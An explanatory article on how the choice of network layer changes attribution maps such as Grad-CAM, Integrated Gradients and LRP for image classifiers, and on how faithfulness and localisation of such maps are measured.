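# How the choice of network layer changes attribution maps, and how to judge whether a map is faithful

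## What an attribution map is and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much that part contributed to a given output of a neural network. The parts are pixels or patches in an image, and word pieces in a text. Software usually displays an image's scores as a coloured overlay, so the maps are also called heatmaps or saliency maps. They matter most when someone has to act on the output. A network that finds a tumour in a scan returns little more than a yes or a no, so the doctor would like to know whether the answer came from the tumour or from something else in the picture.

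A network does not record why it produced an output, so an attribution map has to be calculated separately. This raises two questions. The first is which layer the map should come from, since the same method gives different maps at different layers. The second is how to tell whether a map is right, since nobody has the true scores to compare it with.

### An image classifier as a chain of layers

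An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a number, the class score, for each class it can recognise. Attribution methods mostly work with this score before the network turns it into a probability. The network computes the scores from the pixels through a chain of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and passes them through a simple nonlinear function to produce values called activations. This function is often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a convolutional network, a layer slides the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so its activations are also arranged in grids, called channels. A layer has many channels, each with its own weights, so different patterns raise the values in different channels.

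These patterns grow more complex with depth, meaning distance from the input. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) sketches the progression as edges, corners, rectangles, boxes and finally cars. Researchers can see it by searching for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), this search yields single colours or a few repeating textures for the first convolutional layer, and cups, garbage bins and geese for high layers. The textbook adds that many units yield nothing a person can interpret and that people often hand-pick the pictures they publish, so the progression from edges to objects is only a tendency.

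The grid also shrinks in deeper layers. In the network of *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a late layer has a grid of 14×14 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16×16 pixels, though its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, is usually larger. A map from that layer can show which region of the hand matters but cannot resolve the boundaries of single fingers. After the final spatial layer, which is the last layer with a grid, many networks average each channel over all positions (global average pooling), which removes the positional information. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the final convolutional layer has the strongest semantics but the coarsest grid.

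### Six ways to compute the scores

Write $x$ for the input, $x_i$ for one of its parts and $f(x)$ for the class score. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the class score changes when pixel $i$ changes very slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies this rate by the value of the pixel,

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which in a purely linear model is exactly the amount that the pixel adds to the class score.

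Networks are not linear, and a slope at one point can mislead. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with a single input at $x = 1$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to about 0.993, so the input accounts for nearly everything. But the curve has flattened out by then: its slope at 1 is about 0.034, and both the gradient and Input×Gradient rate the input as close to irrelevant. Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the slope over the straight line from a reference input $x'$, the baseline (often a black image), to the actual input:

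$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in the example the input receives its full 0.993.

Occlusion needs no slopes at all. One covers a patch $p$ of the image with some reference value, runs the network again and records the drop,

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with the patch covered; sliding the patch across the image gives the map.

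Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ holds an amount $R_j$, its relevance, and distributes it among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. In this basic form, the total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the class score. Practitioners often use variants of the rule, and different variants at different layers.

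Grad-CAM scores the cells of a layer's grid instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps. For each channel $A^k$, average the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ cells of the grid; then use these averages as weights, add up the weighted channels and keep only the positive values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

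Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid. One has the value 4 in the lower left cell, zeros elsewhere and an average gradient of 0.5. The other has the value 2 in both upper cells, zeros below and an average gradient of −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the lower left, −0.5 in each upper cell and 0 in the lower right. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the lower left cell remains. Interpolation then stretches the small map to the size of the image, a step called upsampling. Averaging the gradients treats a channel as equally relevant everywhere and, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, dilutes the signal from a small lesion into the surrounding background.

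The methods are usually applied at different depths in the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that gradient-based methods and occlusion typically score the input itself, and LRP too normally runs back to the pixels. Grad-CAM typically scores the final spatial layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail, which the fully connected layers after it lose. The formulas don't require these choices, and each of the six methods can treat the activations of an intermediate layer as its input.

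### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Plausibility and faithfulness are both good qualities in an attribution map, and they are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasoned. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, uses a stricter working definition, in which a faithful map marks all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

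If a classifier recognises boats by the water under them, a faithful map highlights the water and not the boat, even though this looks wrong. A map that outlines the hull would be unfaithful because the classifier doesn't rely on the hull.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a classifier in a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local image features statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes, and compared its LRP maps with those of a neural network fine-tuned on the same kind of images. For boats, the network's relevance followed the silhouette. The Fisher vector model's relevance lay on the water at the bottom of the image, and boats that blocked the view of the water often counted against the class "boat". Average precision on boats was 71% for the Fisher vector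 model and 77% for the network, so there was little sign of the problem in the test results.

A photograph of a shipwreck on land gives some evidence that the map was right to highlight the water and that LRP had not simply gone astray. The network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline, but the Fisher vector model labelled the picture an aeroplane. That label is stronger evidence than the map because it does not depend on LRP, though it comes from a single image. The horse photographs provide firmer evidence. About a fifth of them carried a copyright tag, and the LRP maps of the Fisher vector model centred on the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the model no longer recognised a horse; when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model recognised a horse there. These edits confirmed the map, even though no viewer would have called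 it plausible.

Without an experiment of this kind, a viewer can judge a map only by how plausible it looks, which does not show whether it is faithful. Mucsányi and colleagues call it confirmation bias to judge an explanation by what a person would have used, without investigating what the model used. They find this in well-known papers. For example, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients reported that its results made "intuitive sense" because, in a translation model, the German words *und* and *morgen* drew most of their attribution from "and" and "morning". A translator would expect this, but the model might have relied on something else. A surprising map is just as hard to interpret, because it may reflect a flaw in the model or the data, or a failure of the attribution method, and a viewer cannot tell which by looking at one map. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that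 are plausible but unfaithful the dangerous ones, because people will act on them.

### Why there is no ground truth

In most of machine learning, people settle such doubts by labelling data, and many evaluations of attribution maps use boxes drawn around the object, here a boat. But a box records only where the boat is. Whoever drew it looked at the photograph and not at the model, so the box would be the same for the network that relied on the hull and the classifier that relied on the water. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that annotations exist for a target's location but not for attribution, and that a faithful map will score badly on location whenever the model relies on context.

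It is hard to check a map against the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says that researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies because the decision process is not directly observable. If a classifier's weights are available, researchers can inspect every weight and activation, so the process is unobservable only in the sense that its complete record consists of millions of arithmetic operations rather than one score per pixel. Mucsányi and colleagues point out a circularity here. The model is a perfectly sound account of itself, but people want an explanation because nobody can take that account in, and if they already had a correct explanation, they would not need a method to produce one.

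Computing the scores from the operations requires a definition of "contribution", and there are several. They largely agree for a sum but give different scores when inputs interact, even in a function of two variables simple enough to inspect completely. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where both inputs are necessary for the output. The table compares it with a plain sum and with a function for which either input is enough.

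| Scores for the two inputs at (1, 1) | Sum: $x_1 + x_2$ | Both needed: $x_1x_2$ | Either enough: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion, replacing an input with 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

None of these entries is a mistake. Removing either factor of the product reduces the output to zero, so occlusion credits each input with the whole output, and the credits sum to twice the output. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients credits must sum to the output, and the method splits them evenly. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second input changes on the way to (1, 1), so it receives all the credit. The last column is perhaps more worrying for images. If a classifier could recognise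 a boat by the hull alone or by the sail alone, covering either one would not change the output, and occlusion would mark both as irrelevant.

Attribution methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the inputs. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports an earlier theoretical result that if one assumes too little about the model, even a large positive score from a classical method does not show that the feature matters to the prediction.

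Attribution maps are still not all equally good. The definitions differ on how to divide credit among inputs that all contribute to the class score, but they differ much less on an input that cannot affect the score at all. Such an input contributed nothing, so a map that highlights it is wrong. Researchers have built several kinds of test on partial criteria like this one, though the tests' results do not always match.

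## How the choice of layer enters the calculation

An attribution method scores the inputs of a function. When the method is applied at a later layer, the function includes only the part of the network after that layer, and its inputs are activations instead of pixels. A pixel map and a late-layer map can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they describe different calculations.

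### Splitting the network in two

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, write the choice of layer as a split of the network into two parts:

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}} .$$

The circle means that $f_{\text{pre}}$ runs first and passes its result to $f_{\text{explain}}$. The first part contains all layers up to the chosen one and turns the image $x$ into activations $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$. The second part turns these activations into the class score. The attribution method treats $f_{\text{pre}}$ as a fixed preprocessing step, like cropping the image, and assigns scores to the activations, which are the inputs of $f_{\text{explain}}$. For a pixel map, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the whole network. For Grad-CAM at its usual layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional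 layers and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the classifier head.

The head can be very small. In a ResNet, a common convolutional design that can have more than a hundred layers, it consists of global average pooling and one layer of weights. A map at the final spatial layer then explains only an average and a weighted sum. It shows which grid positions contributed evidence for the class, but not how the earlier layers produced that evidence from the pixels. Rao and colleagues consider explaining the head much easier than explaining the whole network, and they think it unfair to compare a method that explains only the head with one that goes back to the pixels.

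In software, the split is a single setting. Users of pytorch-grad-cam, a software library for such maps, need to choose a target layer. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the library's introduction, lists common choices, including the last block for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the last feature layer for VGG, an older design that ends in several fully connected layers. A map made with these choices explains the head.

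The choice of layer also changes what it means for an input to be absent. Input×Gradient gives a black pixel, whose value is zero, a score of zero, and so does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Mucsányi and colleagues object that black can carry information, as it does on a black car, so these pixels may matter a lot to the prediction and still score zero. At a hidden layer that follows a ReLU, zero means that a unit did not respond, which is arguably a better notion of absence. With occlusion, the choice of layer also affects how much of the image is covered. Rao and colleagues covered 16×16 pixels at a time in the image and 5×5 cells at the later layers, where each patch corresponds to a much larger part of the image.

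### Cancellation between neighbouring pixels

A network with four inputs and two hidden units is enough to make the two kinds of map disagree:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

Each hidden unit responds to the difference between two neighbouring inputs, like a simple edge detector. For the input $x = (5, 4, 2, 0)$, the hidden units are $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$, and the output is 3.

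At the hidden layer both gradients are 1, so Input×Gradient gives $(1, 2)$, and the second half of the input scores twice as high as the first. At the input the gradients are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and the scores are $(5, -4, 2, 0)$. Many heatmaps show only positive scores, which total 5 for the first half and 2 for the second, so the first half now looks more important, although the network, the input and the method are the same. The signed scores still match the hidden layer's when summed over each half, giving $5 - 4 = 1$ for the first and $2 + 0 = 2$ for the second.

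The first half has large input scores because it is bright. If both $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise by 100, their difference stays the same, and so do the hidden units, the output and the hidden-layer scores, but the input scores of the first half become 105 and −104. These scores are calculated correctly, but they almost cancel, so a viewer who sees only the positive one will overestimate how much that half contributes to the output.

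A deep network takes differences like these in layer after layer, so neighbouring pixels can receive large scores of opposite sign. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes the resulting pixel maps as looking so much like white noise that they no longer differ usefully between classes. A hidden unit avoids part of this problem because it has already combined its inputs. According to *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019), each hidden unit corresponds to a group of input elements and captures how they depend on one another. Occlusion with a large enough patch has a similar effect. Setting the whole first half of the toy input to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting the second half to zero lowers it by 2, whereas setting only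 $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 3 to 7.

One can also add up the pixel scores afterwards. In a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, the Input×Gradient scores of all pixels sum to the class score, apart from the biases, which are constants that layers add to their weighted sums. Rao and colleagues infer that if each part of the output depends on only a small window of pixels, summing the scores over that window gives the window's contribution. They therefore smoothed pixel maps with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores in its neighbourhood, and compared the results with Grad-CAM maps from the final spatial layer. They tested on 2×2 grids of photographs and gave each map a localisation score for how much of it fell on the correct photograph.

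For Integrated Gradients on VGG11, smoothing raised the rank correlation between the localisation scores of the pixel maps and the Grad-CAM maps from 0.34 to 0.80 with a kernel 129 pixels wide, and to 0.71 with a kernel 257 pixels wide. On ResNet18, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.63. The two kinds of map therefore tend to score well or badly on the same images, though this doesn't show that they agree pixel by pixel. Still, the increase suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between the layers came from local cancellation.

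Smoothing helped Input×Gradient less. Its correlation with Grad-CAM reached 0.49 on VGG11 but never exceeded 0.18 on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues attribute the low ResNet18 correlation to batch normalisation, a step that centres activations around zero. They say it scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves information into the biases. Smoothing also brought no systematic improvement on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. Input×Gradient scores leave out the biases. In the toy network, if $h_1$ were $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 3)$, its value would be 4, but the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would still sum to 1. The remaining 3 comes from the bias and belongs to no pixel, so summing over pixels cannot recover it.

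Some variants of LRP avoid the cancellation by discarding negative contributions during the backward pass. In the toy network, the basic rule gives $(5, -4, 2, 0)$, the same as Input×Gradient. The $z^+$-rule distributes relevance only among inputs that raised a unit's activation, and it gives $(1, 0, 2, 0)$. The halves again score 1 to 2, as they do at the hidden layer, but $x_2$ now scores zero even though it lowered the output by 4. Rao and colleagues think such variants produce tidy pixel maps because they discard negative contributions. The signs assigned at the final layer stay the same all the way to the image, so the pixel map largely depends on how good the final-layer scores were.

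### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging gradients

Grad-CAM has a further source of error, because it gives each channel a single weight. Suppose that the chosen layer has one channel and that the head adds up the top row of the grid and ignores the bottom row:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

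The class score is 4, and all of it comes from the upper left cell. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole channel by this number:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower right cell looks as important as the upper left one, even though the head never uses the lower right cell. If both 4s were in the bottom row, the class score would be zero, but Grad-CAM would still mark both cells.

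Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to remove this error. It multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and only then adds up the channels:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}, \qquad \text{here} \quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is Input×Gradient at a hidden layer, summed over the channels, and at the image itself the two methods are the same.

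Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in one setting. If the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the class score is

$$f = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b .$$

The gradient with respect to each activation is then its weight $w^k_{ij}$, and the HiResCAM scores are the terms of this sum, grouped by cell. The proof does not cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for an arbitrary layer. They describe the result as a guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations the model used. This holds for cells of the final grid, but the proof concerns $f_{\text{explain}}$ and does not show which pixels determined a cell's activations.

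They also compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM deviated from the terms of the sum for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's deviation was zero, but this follows from its definition, so it is not separate evidence for the method. In a second experiment, crowd workers compared the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which method had produced which map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, the Grad-CAM map was judged more focused in 53% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 26%. Grad-CAM's averaging thus made its maps more plausible but less faithful to the head. In other experiments, Grad-CAM has marked regions that cannot affect the class score.

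### Why the methods coincide before global average pooling

The averaging does no damage if the head itself treats all cells alike. In a network with global average pooling and one layer of weights, the class score is

$$f = \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

in every one of the $Z$ cells. The average of identical numbers is the same number, so Grad-CAM's weight for channel $k$ is also $w_k/Z$. Before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both give cell $(i,j)$ the score

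$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z} A^k_{ij} .$$

Input×Gradient scores each activation separately, and its scores add up to the same number for each cell. Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, uses $w_k$ without dividing by $Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues note that this constant disappears when the map is normalised for display.

More methods give the same scores as these at this layer, because the head is a weighted sum and most definitions of contribution give the same result for a sum. They include Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero activations, and occlusion if it sets one cell to zero in all channels. The plain gradient is the exception because it has the same value in every cell, which produces a flat map. Accordingly, Rao and colleagues found that its localisation score on ResNet18 did not vary at this layer.

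ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way, so the choice among these methods hardly matters at their final spatial layer. Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from their networks to see any difference. The methods can produce different maps at earlier layers, where the gradient generally varies from cell to cell, and in networks such as VGG with several fully connected layers.

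The position of the ReLU can also make their results differ. Grad-CAM adds up the channels and then removes negative totals, while pytorch-grad-cam includes a variant that removes negative values before adding up. The cancellation problem can therefore also occur between channels in Grad-CAM. If one channel contributes 3 to a cell and another contributes −2, the cell scores 1 with Grad-CAM and 3 with the variant.

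### From grid cells to pixels

The hidden-layer scores $(1, 2)$ in the toy network do not show which inputs went into $h_2$, so one must also know that $h_2$ depends on $x_3$ and $x_4$ to conclude that the second half of the input mattered more. In a convolutional network, upsampling relies on the assumption that each cell represents the pixels directly beneath it. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ began by mirroring the photograph, the map would highlight the wrong side, and nothing in the attribution method would reveal the error. Draelos and Carin consider upsampling acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but these networks preserve them only approximately.

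The interpolation adds a small error of its own. Most software uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the nearest cells according to distance. If a cell with value 4 lies next to a cell with value 0, the pixels on their border get 2, and some colour spreads into the second cell even though it contributed nothing. Rao and colleagues saw such leakage in a test where only one of four photographs could affect the class score. Gradient-based methods gave the other three exactly zero, so the researchers attributed the slight losses at later layers to upsampling. The choice of interpolation can also affect an evaluation. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020), replacing bilinear with linear upsampling halved the size of one measured effect.

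A larger error comes from the receptive field, which is much wider than the patch beneath the cell. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate its width by working backwards from a single cell. A layer with a kernel of width $k$ that moves in steps of $s$ turns a width of $r$ into

$$s \cdot r + (k - s) .$$

A small network might have a convolution of width 3, a pooling layer of width 2 that moves in steps of 2, and another convolution of width 3. If we trace one final cell back through these layers, the width of the region it depends on grows from 1 to 3, then to 6, then to 8 pixels at the input. Neighbouring final cells are therefore 2 pixels apart, but each depends on a region of 8 × 8 pixels. The difference between spacing and region width is far larger in real networks. The final cells of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152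 are all 32 pixels apart, and their receptive fields are 212, 483 and 1,507 pixels wide. Images for these networks are often only 224 pixels wide, so in the two ResNets every final cell can depend on every pixel.

However, most of those pixels have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. Many paths through the network connect a pixel in the centre of the receptive field to the cell, but very few connect a pixel at the edge. For example, with four convolutional layers whose filters are 2 pixels wide, the five pixels of a one-dimensional receptive field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the cell. As layers are added, this distribution approaches a Gaussian bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in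 proportion to the number of layers. In a network for segmenting street scenes, Luo and colleagues calculated a full receptive field of 505 pixels and measured an effective one of about 100 pixels before training and 150 after.

Even the effective field is much wider than a cell. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, measured it for the last feature map of VGG-16, where each cell of the 14×14 grid covers a patch of 16×16 pixels. They averaged the gradients over many images and fitted a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. According to this fit, only about 4% of the cell's sensitivity falls on the patch that upsampling assigns to it.

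Kim and colleagues therefore replaced bilinear interpolation with a Gaussian of the measured width, so that each cell spreads its score over the area that normally influences it. They combined this with unaveraged gradients, using the formula that Draelos and Carin later called HiResCAM. To test the maps, they used each one as a mask on its image and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The average drop was 46.6% for Grad-CAM and 21.9% for their method. Part of this gain may have come from wider maps that hid less of the image, so they repeated the test with exactly half of the pixels visible. The difference was then much smaller, with drops of 47.9% and 39.9%. They also found that unaveraged gradients with a Gaussian of 20 pixels gave maps much like those of Grad-CAM, which suggests that Grad-CAM's averaging smooths the map by an amount that nobody has chosen.

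*FeatUp* (2024) does the opposite and makes the maps sharper. It uses a learned upsampler to enlarge the activations from 14×14 to 224×224 before calculating the map, and it reports better results on the same kind of confidence measure. The two results come from different networks, so they do not contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that such a measure can determine how widely a cell's score should spread. The fine detail in a *FeatUp* map comes from the separately trained upsampler, whereas the model under study used only the coarse grid.

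The cells may also be slightly out of place. The formulas of Araujo and colleagues put the centre of the first cell's receptive field at pixel 15.5 in VGG-16, the middle of its 32-pixel patch, but at pixel 2 in their version of ResNet-50. Interpolation that centres each cell on its patch would draw the whole ResNet-50 map about 14 pixels too far right and too far down.

Whether these errors matter depends on how precisely the map must locate a feature. With a standard deviation of 32 pixels, a peak in a VGG-16 map can distinguish a dog on the left of a 224-pixel image from a cat on the right, but can hardly distinguish the dog's ear from its collar. The assumption behind upsampling is reasonable when the cells are aligned and the effective receptive field is small compared with the distances between the features. It is weaker for small lesions and for networks with wide effective fields.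 Luo and colleagues found that subsampling and dilated convolutions, whose kernels have gaps, widen the field, and that skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, narrow it.

Anyone who doubts a highlight can test it with the procedure Luo and colleagues used for their measurements. They set the gradient to 1 at one cell and to 0 at all others, then passed it back to the image. For a single photograph, the result shows which pixels that cell was sensitive to, including any far from its patch. However, the result is also a pixel-level gradient map and is as noisy as other maps of that kind.

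## What measurements show about maps from different depths

Researchers usually compare maps from different depths by their localisation scores on photographs where the object's position is known. In most of these comparisons, maps from the final spatial layer score much better than maps from the input. The scores are informative about the methods, but a high score does not establish that a map is faithful.

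### The pointing game and the grid pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For each class that appears in a photograph, the test uses only the highest-scoring pixel in the map for that class. The pixel counts as a hit if it lies on an annotated object of the class, and as a miss otherwise. A method's result is the share of hits for each class, averaged over all classes.

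The scoring rules of the pointing game matter when maps differ in coarseness. Zhang and colleagues also counted a hit if the top-scoring pixel lay within 15 pixels of the object, because some of the maps they compared had only 7 cells along the shorter side. The way ties are handled can matter too. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), KernelSHAP, which gives every pixel in a segment of the image the same score, won with 96.1% under a rule that counted a hit if any of the top-scoring pixels lay on the object. It lost its lead when the researchers instead drew one of these pixels at random.

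Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. Pointing at the centre of every image scores 69.5% on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, without any model or map. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Pointing at the centre scores 42.6% on that subset. *READ* (2026), which concerns video classifiers, also reports substantial localisation scores for a map that always marks the centre.

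The grid pointing game avoids this problem. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), who introduced it in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, joined photographs of different classes into a grid and computed a map for one class at a time. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell with the correct photograph:

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{cell } c} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)} .$$

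Here $A^+(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the correct cell receives 6 units of positive attribution and the other three receive 1, 2 and 1, the score is 0.6. A map that spreads its scores evenly gets the chance level of 0.25 on a 2×2 grid. The grid pointing game uses the whole map and needs no hand-drawn boxes, but it ignores negative scores.

### Scores at the input, middle and final layers

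Rao and colleagues played the grid pointing game at several depths of seven convolutional networks: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. These designs date from 2014 to 2017, so the results describe an older generation of image classifiers. They built 500 grids of 2×2 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed a map for each of the four classes in a grid, which gave 2,000 attributions per method at each layer. They used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99 when given each one alone.

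The first comparison covered the input, a middle layer and the final spatial layer. In VGG19, for example, these were the image, the ninth convolutional layer and the sixteenth. The table shows the pattern for the main methods.

| Method | Input | Middle layer | Final spatial layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients | Near chance | Better | Good, similar to Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Good |
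| Occlusion | Lowest of its three scores | Better | Best of its three scores |
| LRP, main configuration | Good | Good | Good |

Rao and colleagues extended the comparison to all depths for some methods. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients improved steadily towards the end of the network, while Grad-CAM stayed poor until close to the final layer. At the input of VGG19, Grad-CAM's median score was below chance, and its maps marked edges all over the grid, whatever the class.

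The choice of layer therefore mattered more than the choice among Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM at the final layer localises far better than Integrated Gradients at the input, which is how the two are commonly compared, but the difference disappears when both are applied at the same layer.

Part of this agreement was inevitable because five of the seven networks use global average pooling, and the three methods coincide just before it. The methods could have disagreed in the two VGG networks, but they still performed similarly. On VGG19, their localisation scores at the final layer were also strongly correlated across grids, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids.

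Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much of the network a map explains and how well it localises, and they leave the choice to the user. However, the low localisation scores at the input have at least two possible causes. The methods may fail to trace the evidence back through many layers, or they may trace it correctly but produce positive and negative attributions that largely cancel.

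### Smoothing the pixel maps

The smoothing experiments by Rao and colleagues support the second explanation, at least for Integrated Gradients. On VGG19, smoothing with a kernel 129 pixels wide, the best of those tested, raised the rank correlation with the localisation scores of final-layer Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78. The result for VGG11 was much the same. With a 257-pixel kernel, the pixel maps localised better than final-layer Grad-CAM, although they explained the whole network.

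Smoothing could not have produced this result if the original maps had contained no information about the class. If positive and negative scores were scattered at random over the grid, their local averages would be random too, and the correct cell would still receive about a quarter of the positive attribution on average. The unsmoothed maps must therefore have contained the class information in the balance between positive and negative scores, which the grid pointing game does not measure.

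The best kernel in Rao and colleagues' tests was 129 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of a quarter of that, or about 32 pixels. Kim and colleagues measured almost the same value for the width of the effective receptive field of a cell in the last feature map of VGG-16. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that smoothing works by adding up the scores within the region that a late cell responds to.

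*Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports a related result from benchmarks meant to measure faithfulness rather than localisation. Removing the high spatial frequencies from gradient-based maps, which also smooths them, improved their scores. Some gradient-based methods then rivalled methods that use only the model's outputs.

Smoothing again helped Input×Gradient less in networks with batch normalisation. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the correlation between Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM from 0.20 to 0.44 on VGG19, but only from 0.10 to 0.18 on ResNet152. Input×Gradient also showed no systematic improvement on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, so ResNet152's depth and skip connections are unlikely to explain its smaller gain. Smoothing raised the correlation for Integrated Gradients on ResNet152 from 0.16 to 0.48. Integrated Gradients may cope better with bias terms because its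 scores always sum to the change in the class score between the baseline and the image.

### Why relevance propagation scores well at every depth

LRP was an exception only in some configurations, where it localised well even at the input. In their main configuration, Rao and colleagues used a close variant of the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the $z^+$-rule, which ignores negative contributions, in nearly all convolutional layers. They then replaced the $z^+$-rule with the $\gamma$-rule, which multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before distributing the relevance. The $\gamma$-rule counts positive and negative contributions equally when $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the $z^+$-rule as $\gamma$ grows.

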